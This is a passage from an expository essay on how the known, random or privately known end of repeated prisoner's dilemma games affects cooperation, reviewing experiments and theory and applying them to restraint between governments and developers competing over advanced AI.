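A random end increased cooperation in every experiment with separate rounds, but not in the one where people could respond almost instantly. Speed is the most likely reason for the exception. Bigoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea that varied speed directly, in games that always lasted 60 seconds. People who could move only eight times in a game achieved less than half as much cooperation as those who could move at any moment. This effect is larger than that of any ending in the table.

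In the experiments with rounds, a known end lowers cooperation mostly in the last few rounds, so the longer the game, the less it lowers the average. Leaving out the last three rounds raises Normann and Wallace's average cooperation rate for the known end only from 42 to 44 per cent. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Tan and Wei in which groups of five played either ten rounds or a random game with a δ of 0.9. Average contributions did not differ significantly, but they dropped steeply in the late rounds of the fixed games and held up in the random ones. Engle-Warnick and Slonim compared trust games with five fixed rounds and with a δ of 0.8, and found similar behaviour early but less trust later under the fixed end.

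Payoffs also affect cooperation. In Normann and Wallace's game, cheating a cooperator brought an extra 200 points, and each later round of mutual defection earned a player 450 fewer points than mutual cooperation. In Dal Bó's game A, the corresponding figures were 35 and 30. When payoffs favor cooperation as strongly as in Normann and Wallace's game, even people who know the last round have good reason to start by cooperating and see how long it lasts. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reviewed earlier experiments with fixed endings, ran a new one, and found that the payoffs and length of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, although backward induction implies that neither should matter.

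With experience, people slowly learn to reason backwards from the last round, as they are cheated near the end and decide to defect first next time. Bigoni and colleagues cite an earlier version of Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's review as confirming that players in games with separate rounds learn to start defecting sooner. In Dal Bó's four-round games, which had a known end, average cooperation was 32 per cent in the first game and between 15 and 21 per cent from the seventh game on. In his games with a random end and a δ of 3/4, it began at 40 per cent and was between 42 and 54 per cent from the seventh game on. The gap roughly tripled within ten games, though some cooperation remained even when the end was known.

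Anderson and colleagues summarise Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey as showing that cooperation is generally higher under random endings and that experience widens the difference. A higher δ also raises cooperation more in experiments where people play many games than in those where they play one.

This matters for anyone hoping that an uncertain end will restrain rivals over advanced AI, because those rivals will not be able to practise the whole game repeatedly. The nearest laboratory equivalents are people's first games, where an uncertain end has a modest effect, mostly because cooperation doesn't collapse late in the game. But inexperience also helps sustain cooperation when the end is known. Governments that have never been through such an endgame may keep cooperating for longer than backward induction implies, at least if they behave like the students in these experiments.

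### What players expect of each other

The way a game ends also changes what people expect from their partners. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) had people play games with fixed and random endings and asked them to predict what the other player would do. Their predictions were generally accurate, and they anticipated that behaviour would develop differently in the two kinds of game.

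A 2021 version of the study reports that people underestimated their partners' willingness to cooperate early in random games and overestimated it late in fixed ones. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that the same history of play led to different beliefs in the two games. A partner who has cooperated three times in a row is more likely to cooperate again if nobody knows when the game will stop.

People mostly chose strategies that made sense given their beliefs. But people with different strategies held different beliefs, and Aoyagi and colleagues found that they tended to overestimate how many others played as they did. This could help explain why so many people defect even when cooperation is risk dominant. A player who intends to defect, and assumes most others do too, will see defection as a sensible precaution. Early pessimism in games with a random end would make this worse, since a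 defection in round 1 gives the partner a reason to defect in round 2.

### How far a laboratory ending resembles a real one

Reinhard Selten, whose chain-store example showed how a reputation can unravel, objected to any use of random endings in experiments. He and two colleagues argued in 1997 that participants know no session can go on for ever, so the logic of a known last round still applies. Anderson and colleagues ran into this limit in their experiment. Three of the random groups were still playing after ten or eleven rounds and time was running short, so the experimenters changed the rules mid-game to let play continue only if the die showed a one.

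Dal Bó accepts that people may privately think the game is more likely to end than the die implies. But a higher δ should still make them expect more future rounds, unless their private guess moves the other way, so comparisons between different values of δ remain informative. The objection also can't explain why people who faced a die behaved so differently from people who faced four fixed rounds, since the die should have made no difference if everyone were reasoning back from the end of the session.

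Fréchette and Yuksel tested whether the details of a random end matter, by comparing four procedures that standard theory treats as equivalent. All used a discount factor of 0.75:

- After each round, the game ended with a probability of one in four, as in most experiments.
- Players had four certain rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each time, before a random end began.
- Players made their choices in blocks of four rounds, and learnt only after each block whether the game had already stopped.
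- Players had four certain rounds with shrinking payoffs and then made one final choice, between grim trigger and always defecting, that settled the value of all later rounds.

Under all four procedures, people cooperated much less when Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs so that mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. But players behaved differently under the last procedure, which had no random end. As they gained experience, their final choice stopped depending on what their partner had done earlier, and their play in the first four rounds came to resemble play in a game of fixed length. Players evidently needed an uncertain number of actual later rounds in which to respond to each other, not just a promise of future rewards.

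The ordinary random end produced the most cooperation. When players expected a longer game at the same discount factor, fewer used grim trigger and more defected throughout. Theory does not explain this result, which suggests some caution in applying findings from games ended by dice to politics, where leaders also discount the future.

These experiments differ from real encounters in ways no procedure can remove. In Dal Bó's game A, cheating a cooperator brought an extra 17.5 cents and cost the victim 27.5 cents in every round, including the last, whereas the loser of a decisive encounter may lose everything, including the means to respond. The die also stops the game only after both players have moved, so nobody in these random games knowingly plays a last round. The experiments therefore show how people behave when they can't tell whether the end has come and the stakes stay the same.

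Most of these experiments also involve only two players. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied group size in games with a random end and near-instant responses. They held constant the payoffs for being the only cooperator, being the only defector, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, so the minimum δ for cooperation did not change. Cooperation still fell as groups grew. If that holds outside the laboratory, results from pairs will overstate how well a random end can restrain half a dozen competing AI developers.

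## When the chance of ending rises or falls over time

If a die roll after each round decides whether a game ends, the chance of ending is the same in round 100 as in round 1. The chance of a decisive encounter over AI is probably less steady, since it depends on how capable the systems are. When the chance changes over time, players need to know how likely each later round is, as well as the next one.

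### Counting the rounds still to come

Let δₜ be the chance that another round follows round t. A player in round t can then expect the following number of further rounds:

Eₜ = δₜ + δₜδₜ₊₁ + δₜδₜ₊₁δₜ₊₂ + …

Cheating a grim-trigger partner in round t gains T − R at once and costs R − P in each further round. It doesn't pay as long as

Eₜ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

In the running game the gain and the loss are both 2, so grim trigger is an equilibrium only if the expected number of further rounds, Eₜ, is at least 1 at every date the players might reach. With a constant hazard, Eₜ is always δ/(1 − δ), which gives the usual threshold of δ = 0.5. For cooperation to be risk dominant, players need to expect at least 1.5 further rounds at the start.

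Cooperation can survive one very dangerous round. Suppose the present round has a 90 per cent chance of being the last, but the chance of ending then drops to 10 per cent for good. If the relationship survives this round, it will last ten more on average, so the players can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 further round, which is just enough to sustain cooperation. If the chance of ending stayed at 90 per cent, they could expect only 0.11. Rivals in a crisis therefore have more reason to hold back if they think a long calm would follow.

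### A known latest date

Suppose both players know that the game will last at most ten rounds and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the last.

| Round reached | Chance that it is the last | Expected further rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 33% | 1 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

The rule holds through round 8 and fails in the last two rounds, so cooperation unravels from there back to round 1, even though the chance of a second round is nine in ten. In round 8, for example, the players can still expect one further round, but both will defect in it whatever they do now, so they lose nothing by cheating.

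*Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Carroll, 1987) concludes that cooperative equilibria do not emerge in games with a finite but indefinite number of rounds. Carroll therefore questions the significance of cooperation in endless games. But the argument requires a last possible round, and a game that stops when a die lands on six has none, even though it is practically certain to end.

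A little doubt about the deadline can restore cooperation. Suppose the players in the ten-round example give relations a 10 per cent chance of surviving round 10, and expect a constant hazard of 10 per cent after that. Even in round 10, they can then expect one further round on average, so the rule holds there and in every earlier round. A shared belief that rivals will "probably" settle a matter by 2035 is therefore much less damaging than a shared certainty, provided that relations would last a long time without a settlement.

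### An endless game without cooperation

Removing the latest date is still not always enough. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. A player who cooperates alone gets −3, and one who defects alone gets a temptation payoff, x. The continuation probability falls towards one half without ever reaching it:

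δₜ = ½ + γᵗ/2

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly δ falls.

If x is 4, a player who cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, so cooperation requires the players to expect at least one more round on average. They would expect exactly one if δ were always one half. The actual δ is always a little higher, so grim trigger works at every date. If γ is close enough to 1, almost any outcome that gives both players more than 0 can be an equilibrium.

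If x is 5, cheating gains 3, so the players need to expect 1.5 further rounds. With γ = 0.99, they can expect at least that many for about 160 rounds, while δ stays above 0.6. But the expected number of further rounds keeps falling towards one, so at some point cooperation must stop, and it then unravels back to round 1. Taking turns doesn't help. In this version, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the partner's by 5, so once δ is below 0.6, the promise of a favour in the next round is worth less than the 3 given up by doing one now. Benoît and Krishna report that constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however slowly δ falls.

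Both versions have the same timing, and neither has a last possible round. Cooperation can survive when x is 4 but not when x is 5, so a falling δ doesn't by itself make a game equivalent to a finite one. For rivals over AI, a forecast of when the last encounter will come can't settle whether restraint will hold, because a somewhat larger prize for cheating can prevent cooperation under the same forecast.

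Cooperation does not require an endless game either. Players can cooperate in a game whose length they know exactly if a single round has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the players in the running example have a third option, an embargo. Anyone who imposes an embargo gets −2, and anyone who suffers one without imposing their own gets −3. The best reply to an embargo is another embargo, so it is an equilibrium of a single round for both players to impose embargoes and get −2 each, just as it is for both to defect and get 1 each.

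The players can now cooperate in the first round of a two-round game. They agree to defect in round 2 if both have cooperated, and to impose embargoes if either has cheated. Keeping the agreement gives a player 3 + 1 = 4, while cheating gives 5 − 2 = 3. In a longer game they can cooperate in every round except the last. But after a breach, both sides would be better off defecting than imposing embargoes, so the threat works only if they expect not to talk each other out of it.

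Benoît and Krishna conclude that the length of a game matters less than whether players can still make a severe enough threat near its end.

### Restraint that shrinks with the future

If δ falls to zero over time, cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is impossible, because cheating always gains at least a fixed amount and the future is eventually worth less than that. Players may do better if they can choose how much to cooperate, not just whether to. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, worked out when some cooperation survives.

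Suppose each player can hold back by any amount a, which lowers that player's payoff by a² and raises the other's by a. In a single round, neither would hold back at all, though both would gain most if each chose a = ½. Halving a halves the benefit to the other player but cuts the gain from cheating to a quarter. As future rounds become less likely, players can therefore look for a level of restraint small enough that neither gains by cheating.

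Suppose the chance of another round is 1/2 after round 1, 1/4 after round 2, 1/8 after round 3 and so on. The players can hold back by 1/4 in round 1, 1/8 in round 2, 1/16 in round 3 and so on, and stop holding back for good if anyone cheats. A player who cheats in round 1 gains (1/4)² = 1/16 but loses the rest of the arrangement. That is worth 1/8 to a player who reaches round 2, and the chance of reaching it is 1/2, so the expected loss is also 1/16. The gain and expected loss are equal in every later round too. In round 1, each player gets three quarters of the most that mutual restraint could bring, though they can expect only about 0.64 further rounds.

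How fast can δ fall before this stops working? In the example, the most restraint that players can sustain in one round depends on the next:

aₜ² = δₜ × aₜ₊₁

Each step back in time takes a square root, which halves the logarithm of every later δ, so remote rounds have very little effect. Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition has the same form. For games with smooth payoffs and a single, inefficient equilibrium, some restraint can survive only if the sum of 2⁻ᵗ ln δₜ over all rounds is finite. Halving δ every round easily satisfies this condition, but squaring it every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256) violates it because δ falls too fast. They also proved that if many ordinary rounds come first, the small amount of cooperation left at the end can support almost any mutually beneficial outcome in those earlier rounds.

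Governments could use this kind of gradual restraint in an agreement that caps the computing power used for AI training, because they can loosen a cap by degrees. It is less promising for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to steal a rival's model.

### When nobody knows the hazard

So far the players have known how the chance of ending will change. If the chance is instead constant but they don't know how high it is, each time the game continues for another round is evidence that the chance is low.

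Suppose they start out believing that h is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. They can expect one further round if h is 0.5 and 19 if it is 0.05. The table shows how they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| Rounds survived | Probability that h is 0.05 | Chance that the present round is the last | Expected further rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 66% | 21% | 12.8 |
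| 2 | 78% | 15% | 15.1 |
| 5 | 96% | 7% | 18.3 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5% | 19.0 |

The true hazard never changes, but the players' estimate of it falls from 27.5 to 5 per cent. They have good reason to cooperate even at the start, because the expected number of further rounds is the average of 1 and 19, or 10. Treating the 27.5 per cent average as constant would give only 2.6 expected further rounds, far too few to justify cooperation.

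A small chance of a long relationship can be enough to sustain restraint. If the worse possibility were h = 0.9 instead of 0.5, the players would need to give the better one only about a 5 per cent probability to expect one further round on average. From then on, each round they survived would strengthen the case for cooperating.

This reassurance depends on the hazard being constant. Suppose the players think the hazard is equally likely to be a steady 5 per cent per round or zero for ten rounds and 50 per cent afterwards. If the game lasts ten rounds, they will put the second possibility at 63 per cent, because a game with no early hazard was certain to get that far. Rivals over AI are in a similar position, because years of peaceful competition with weaker systems may provide very little evidence about the hazard once the systems are much stronger.

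### Seeing a deadline that isn't there

Even when people know that the hazard is constant, many behave as though it were rising. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer that followed grim trigger. The players knew this and saw the computer's next move before choosing their own, so they had no reason to worry about what it might do. Cheating gained a player 45 points in that round and lost them 45 in each later round. As in the running game, the best plan was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below.

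Each person played 24 games and always knew the continuation probability. In the main experiment, with 100 students and 149 online workers, this probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A follow-up with 101 other students used values up to 0.85. Only two students in the main experiment, one online worker and three follow-up students made the best choice in every round.

Many people cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, which Duffy and colleagues call end-timing. This can't be the best plan when the chance of ending is constant, yet about 78 per cent of the first group of students, 75 per cent of the second group and 69 per cent of the online workers did it at least once. After adjusting for δ, earlier defections and other factors, Duffy and colleagues found that students in the main experiment were 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in round 3 than in round 1, and 19 points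 less likely in round 4. Among the online workers, a clear drop appeared only in round 5.

One student's choices in the follow-up show the pattern. At δ = 0.85, a game lasts 6.7 rounds on average. The student cooperated for five rounds of one game and defected in the sixth, which happened to be the last. Two games later, the student again defected in the sixth round, but the game continued for nine more. Defecting earned the student an extra 45 points at first but led to a net loss of 360.

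Duffy and colleagues see this as a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event becomes more likely the longer it fails to happen. If a player wrongly believed that the experimenter was certain to stop the game in a particular round, the best plan would be to cooperate until that round and then defect.

Some of the switching was probably error. About half the people in the main experiment also cooperated after setting off the computer's permanent punishment, which can never raise their earnings. But they made this mistake less often with practice, while end-timing became more common. It rose from 10 to 14 per cent of the students' games and from 8 to 12 per cent of the online workers'. The fall in cooperation from round to round was also steeper among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking. Luck may have encouraged end-timing, since 17 per cent of the students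 in the main experiment earned at least as much as the best plan would have, without following it.

If two human players both believe in a deadline that doesn't exist, their cooperation can unravel just as it would with a real one. For example, if you expect your partner to guess that round 6 is the last, you have a reason to defect in round 5.

People also react to the lengths of games they have already finished, even when they know δ and those lengths don't help predict how long the next game will last. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, examined 103 laboratory sessions of the prisoner's dilemma with random endings. In sessions where more than two thirds of the early games lasted at least as long as the median for their δ, people cooperated in the first round of later games 46 per cent of the time, compared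 with 32 per cent in the other sessions. The lengths of the last games in a session did not predict cooperation in the first games, so a hidden difference between sessions probably doesn't explain the result.

Early games mattered at least as much as recent ones, and the effect was still visible in sessions with 72 games or more. Cooperation earns more in games that turn out to be long, so people may have repeated what had worked, and the effect doesn't necessarily mean that they misjudged the chance of a game ending. Mengel and colleagues fitted a learning model that separates what strategies earned in the actual games from what they would have earned in games of the expected length. Both affected later choices, with weights of 0.43 for the actual lengths and 0.57 for the expected length.

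Bigoni and colleagues found that a random end reduced cooperation in games averaging 20 seconds. In their two sessions with short random games, 81 per cent of the first eight games were shorter than the theoretical median of about 14 seconds. Mengel and colleagues reran the experiment with the original lengths and with a reversed set, in which long games replaced short ones. They found that the effect of the random end depended on which lengths people had experienced, which complicates the earlier finding.

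## When players know different things about the end

So far, both players have had the same information about the end, but real rivals often don't. A government may have its own forecast of when a decisive encounter over AI will come, and its rival can only guess at that forecast. This matters because backward induction requires common knowledge of the last round, which is a stronger condition than each player knowing the date.

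Suppose a game has ten rounds. A player who knows this will defect in round 10. But to defect in round 9, the player must expect the partner to defect in round 10 regardless of what happens in round 9, and so must know that the partner knows which round is last. To defect in round 8, the player must also know that the partner knows that the player knows this. Each earlier round requires another layer of knowledge. If a layer is missing, the backward induction stops there, and the threat of retaliation can still sustain cooperation in the rounds before it.

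### How small the gap can be

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, proved that an extremely small gap in common knowledge is enough. The game is finite, and the players know almost everything about its length, T:

- They always know T to within a fixed number of rounds.
- With probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, they know T exactly, and "each knows that the other knows" holds for about εT layers.
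- T differs from its average by an exponentially small amount.

With 1,000 rounds and an ε of 0.01, the players have a 99 per cent chance of knowing the exact length, and their knowledge of each other's knowledge goes about ten layers deep. That is enough to make cooperation unravel in roughly the last ten rounds, but not in the 990 before them.

With this small gap, players are no longer limited to constant defection. They can come close to any outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff the other could hold them to. An earlier version of the paper proved this for equilibria in general, and the published version extends it to equilibria in which every threat is credible.

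People can know a lot about what each other knows without having common knowledge. Suppose two governments agree on a date by letter, and letters sometimes get lost. Each letter confirms that the previous one arrived, which adds a layer of knowledge, but whoever sent the last letter can't be sure that it arrived, so no number of letters produces common knowledge.

### Two signals, five rounds apart

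In *Time to Defect*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007; journal version 2012) created a simpler gap of this kind in the laboratory. They told one player in each pair the true length of the game and gave the other a number five lower. Neither player knew which number they had.

Someone who saw 10 therefore knew the game would last either 10 or 15 rounds, with equal probability. If it was 15, the partner had seen 15 and thought the game might last 20. A partner who saw 20 would have thought it might last 25, and so on. Each player knew a latest possible final round, but no such limit was common knowledge between them.

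The running payoffs show how this can sustain cooperation. Suppose the game lasts 15 rounds, and both players cooperate until they are certain that they are in the last round. The player who saw 10 learns the true length when round 11 begins, and will defect in round 15. The player who saw 15 still doesn't know in round 15 whether the game will end there. If it does, cooperating brings 0. If it continues, cooperating brings 3 in each of rounds 15 to 19 and allows the player to defect for 5 in round 20, for a total of 20. The average is 10, compared with 5.5 from defecting in round 15. The second player therefore cooperates in round 15, which gives the first player a reason to cooperate through round 14 and then exploit that cooperation.

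Constant defection is an equilibrium here too. In the experiment, many players kept cooperating after the round given by their own number. This fits the cooperative equilibrium but only weakly supports the theory, because people also cooperate until quite late when the length is common knowledge.

### When each player knows only their own date

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies players who each know their own leaving date but not their partner's. The game ends when either player leaves, so each knows the latest date it can end.

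Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4. Adding 1 to every payoff then gives the running game, except that a player who cooperates alone gets −1 instead of 0.

Suppose first that the two players' leaving dates are independent and each player has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after any round. The continuation probability δ, the chance that both stay, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (Salmi uses δ for one player's chance of staying, so δ² in the paper is δ here.) Both players plan to cooperate until their own last round and defect in that round. If either defects earlier, both defect from then on.

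The temptation to cheat early is greatest in a player's second-last round. Suppose Ann will leave after round 20, and it is now round 19. She gives up 2 if she cooperates. In return, Bob will cooperate in round 20 and give her 4, unless his own last round is 19 or 20. The chance that he stays past round 20 is 0.81, so her expected return is 3.24. She therefore cooperates in round 19, and also in the rounds before it, when the temptation is weaker. She cheats in round 20, when Bob still cooperates because he doesn't know that she is leaving.

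Ann's plan works as long as 4δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least 0.5. The threshold is the same for players who know nothing about when either of them will leave. If Ann and the other player knew each other's leaving dates, cooperation would unravel completely.

The match is exact only because defecting in this version gains 2 whatever the partner does. Salmi notes that the threshold with private dates is lower if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. In the running game these gains are 2 and 1, and the threshold falls to about 0.41.

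Renault reached a broader result in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (1997). If players are sufficiently patient and enough rounds remain, they can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the game played once.

### When both probably have the same date

Rivals' dates are unlikely to be independent if a single event would end the game for both. Salmi therefore assumes that the two dates are the same with probability α and independent otherwise. With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 4, the simple plan fails once α reaches one third, no matter how low the hazard is.

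The threshold for α is one third because Ann revises her estimate as her date approaches. When the hazard is low, a partner with an independent date would leave first about half the time. If Bob is still there, he is therefore more likely than before to have the same date as Ann, and her estimate of that chance rises from one in three to one in two. She then has only an even chance of getting 4 tomorrow for the 2 she gives up today. If α is any higher, she defects in round 19, Bob expects this if he shares her date, and cooperation begins to unravel.

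Salmi's main theorem is that cooperation is still possible for any α below 1. As the hazard falls towards zero, there are equilibria in which average payoffs approach those of full cooperation. Players cooperate until a fixed number of rounds before their own date, and then choose at random between cooperating and defecting. A partner who knew the end was near would probably have defected by now, so each further round of cooperation suggests that the partner doesn't expect the end yet.

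The arithmetic is easiest in a variant where the game has one end for both players. Each has a 90 per cent chance of learning the date in advance, independently of the other, and otherwise learns nothing. An uninformed player cooperates until someone defects. Salmi's formulas give the following probabilities for an informed player:

| Rounds left after the present one | Chance that an informed player cooperates | Chance that a partner who has cooperated up to and including this round is uninformed |
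| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or more | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | 78% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 57% | 20% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

When an informed player has one round left after the present one and the partner has cooperated until now, there is a 50 per cent chance that the partner is uninformed and will cooperate in the last round too. Cooperating now therefore lowers the player's payoff in this round by 2 and raises the expected payoff in the last round by 0.5 × 4 = 2. The player is indifferent, and so willing to choose at random. The probabilities in the table create the same indifference in each of the other rounds where players randomise.

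Cooperation does not last long once the randomising starts. If both players are informed, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one defects in the first two rounds of randomising. But in a game of several hundred rounds, the players still cooperate in nearly all of them.

The final phase grows slowly as each player becomes more certain that the other knows the date. It covers the six rounds before the last one if there is a 10 per cent chance that the partner is uninformed, 12 if the chance is 1 per cent, and 18 if it is 0.1 per cent. If governments take six months to discover and answer a breach, six effective rounds last three years. Two governments that each think it 90 per cent likely that the other knows the date would then have no period of assured cooperation left if the decisive encounter were less than three years away.

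This equilibrium also demands a lot of the players, because an informed player who is indifferent has no reason of their own to cooperate with a probability of 57 per cent rather than 90, yet the partner's willingness to cooperate depends on that probability. It is easier to believe that people would have roughly similar doubts about when their partners will defect. Salmi points out that cooperation also declines steeply near the end of ordinary fixed-length experiments, as if people were unsure whether their partners had taken in the announced length. Embrey and colleagues found that players start defecting sooner as they gain experience, which would make sense if experience removes that doubt.

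Salmi also considers a case where only one player is leaving and the other may have heard about it. Cooperation can survive here too, even if the other player has almost certainly heard. A player who has heard keeps cooperating for a while to seem uninformed, which gives the player who is leaving a reason to cooperate as well.

### Doubt about the partner's character

A small chance that the partner always plays tit-for-tat can also sustain cooperation, even when the length of the game is common knowledge. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) explained that a purely calculating player has a reason to pose as a tit-for-tat player for most of a long game and cheat only near the end.

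In Salmi's model, by contrast, everyone knows that both players are calculating, and each is unsure only of what the other knows about the date. Announcing the date would therefore end cooperation in Salmi's model but change nothing in the model of Kreps and colleagues, where players already know it. Proof that a rival would cheat whenever cheating was to their advantage would end cooperation in the Kreps model but not in Salmi's, where players already know this about each other.

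It is less clear how many people build a reputation in this way. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) compared one-round and finitely repeated games to separate reputation building from altruism. Only about a quarter of participants played in a way consistent with reputation building.

### Choosing not to know

If knowing when a game will end harms cooperation so much, players might prefer not to know. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) tested this with 384 people in Jena in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*. Each person played two games of between 7 and 17 rounds, a range everyone knew, and could ask before each game to learn its exact length. About 22 per cent declined.

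| Who knew the length | Cooperation in the second-last round | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

Cooperation usually collapses in the last round, but not knowing the game's length prevented this. When only one player knew the length, that player took advantage of it by cooperating significantly less in the last round than the uninformed partner.

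Pairs who didn't know the game's length gained little overall. They cooperated more than informed pairs in the first round but less after round 4. The later gap was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in cooperation or earnings over the whole game. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues suggest that uninformed players grew increasingly afraid of being cheated in a last round they couldn't predict, and so defected first.

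Choosing to stay ignorant might have reassured partners by signalling good intentions. In the first seven rounds, uninformed pairs cooperated 56 per cent of the time if they knew that both had declined the information, and 37 per cent if they didn't know this. However, both players chose ignorance in only about 5 per cent of pairings, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for other factors. People who decline the information may also already be more trusting, so the experiment can't show that ignorance itself made anyone cooperate.

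It does not directly test Neyman's or Salmi's results either. All the players knew that round 17 was the last possible round, so backward induction implies constant defection whether or not they learnt the exact length.

### When the news becomes public

Salmi advises organisations to tell people privately about changes that will break up their teams. Workers who each hear that their own job is ending can keep helping one another if they are unsure about their colleagues' jobs. If the manager tells everyone in the same meeting, the workers know that nobody will be around to return a favour.

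If governments competing over AI jointly declared that the decisive systems will arrive by a certain year, the declaration could have the same effect as that meeting. Their intelligence services might privately reach the same forecast, even a correct one, and do much less damage, as long as each government still thought the other might expect a later date.

The doubt may not last, though. Salmi expects the result to fail if the players' dates align more closely over time, or if players learn each other's dates by waiting. The period of random defection then has to grow, and full cooperation ends early. Forecasts about AI could easily converge because rivals follow many of the same public results and experts, although hidden capabilities could slow the convergence.

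Even if the doubt lasts, it makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. When each rival is unsure only about what the other knows of the end date, constant defection is still an equilibrium. A government that expects its rival to defect gains nothing by pretending not to know the date.

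## When players can see that the last round has come

Players may be unable to predict the last round but still recognise it when it arrives. Two firms, for example, may not know when a new technology will destroy their market, but both may recognise the final season once they are in it. They are then like two players who see the result of the die before each round instead of after it.

### One lost round and an unchanged threshold

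With the running payoffs, both players defect in a round they know to be the last. Now take a round that they know is not the last. Cheating a grim-trigger partner gains T − R = 2 at once. It costs R − P = 2 in every later round except the last, where both would have defected anyway. The next round is certain to take place, but it has a chance h of being the last, so the cheat loses 2 there only with probability δ. The chance of a loss in the round after that is δ², and so on. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

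δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P) ≥ T − R.

This is the same condition as when the end is hidden, so the threshold is still δ = 0.5. Players who know that another round is coming can expect one more round than players who don't, but they won't cooperate in the last round, and the two effects cancel exactly. The risk-dominance threshold stays at 0.6 for the same reason.

An unpredictable end date thus protects cooperation in the ordinary rounds but not in the last one. When all rounds are alike, players lose little by this. At δ = 0.9, each can expect 28 points instead of 30. They lose far more if the last round matters more than all the others together.

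Each extra round of shared notice removes one more round of cooperation but doesn't affect the rounds before the notice. If both players learn that the end is coming when four rounds remain, including the present one, backward induction leads them to defect in all four. Before the notice arrives, the threshold is still 0.5, because the chance of reaching another round without notice is still δ. Suppose two governments both see a decisive AI system coming two years ahead, and each is sure that the other sees it too. If a breach takes six months to discover and answer, they lose about four effective rounds of restraint.

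### Warnings that may be false

Warnings about AI are unlikely to be as reliable as a die. Suppose an alarm sounds before one round in ten, at random. The chance of another round is 95 per cent after a round without an alarm and 5 per cent after a round with one. If the players cooperate only when there is no alarm, they can expect about six further rounds of cooperation when they are in a round without an alarm, but only about a third of a round when they are in one with an alarm. With the running payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if they expect at least one further round of cooperation, so they cooperate when there is no alarm and defect when there is one, even though the alarm is sometimes false.

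An alarm has to be quite reliable to do this. If there were still at least a 13 per cent chance of another round when it sounded, the players could keep cooperating, because the rounds after a false alarm would probably be quiet again. But if the alarm kept sounding in every later round, the chance would have to be at least 50 per cent each time for cooperation to continue. Evidence that a rival is close to a decisive AI system is more like the alarm that keeps sounding, since the rival won't forget what it has learnt.

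Michael Baye and Dennis Jansen studied a general version of this problem in 1996. In their model the discount factor, which can stand for the chance of another round, changes from round to round, and players see its current value before they move. As Salmi describes their result, players can use grim trigger when the value is high and fall back on the single-round equilibrium when it is low. As the average value approaches 1, this lets them reach any payoffs above those of the single-round equilibrium. The result relies on low values being extremely rare.

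Barlo and Ürgün (2011), in *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games*, explain that the full folk theorem holds if players have to move before they see the value of the discount factor. If they see it first, they cannot achieve the payoffs at the very edge of what is possible, including those from cooperating in every round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Players who can adjust how much they cooperate can still cooperate partially in a bad round. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, models firms that keep prices high by threatening a price war and see the current discount factor, δ, before setting their prices. With a constant δ, two firms can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is instead equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 1, then by Dal Bó's formulas they can charge the monopoly price whenever δ is above about 0.43. Below that,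 they have to agree on a lower price to make undercutting less tempting, and at δ = 0.2 they earn only 46 per cent of the monopoly profit.

On average these firms earn 92 per cent of the monopoly profit, although a constant δ with the same average of 0.6 would give them all of it. Dal Bó proves that more volatility in δ never raises profits. A very high δ can't lift profits above the monopoly level, so rounds with a high δ don't make up for rounds with a low one. Lower expected profits also leave the firms with less to lose by cheating. Dal Bó assumes that each round's δ is independent of the last and warns that the results may not hold otherwise.

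Barlo and Ürgün let δ drift instead, so that its present value is always the best forecast of its later values. They conclude that δ is practically certain to fall close to zero eventually, and that this makes long runs of mutual defection inevitable in every equilibrium. This conclusion conflicts with their own assumption. If δ starts at 0.9, its expected value has to stay at 0.9. Since δ can't rise above 1 to offset a fall, the chance that it ever drops to 0.1 is at most one in nine. Rivals whose forecasts drift this way may therefore never face a long run of bad rounds.

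### A random game with a visible last round

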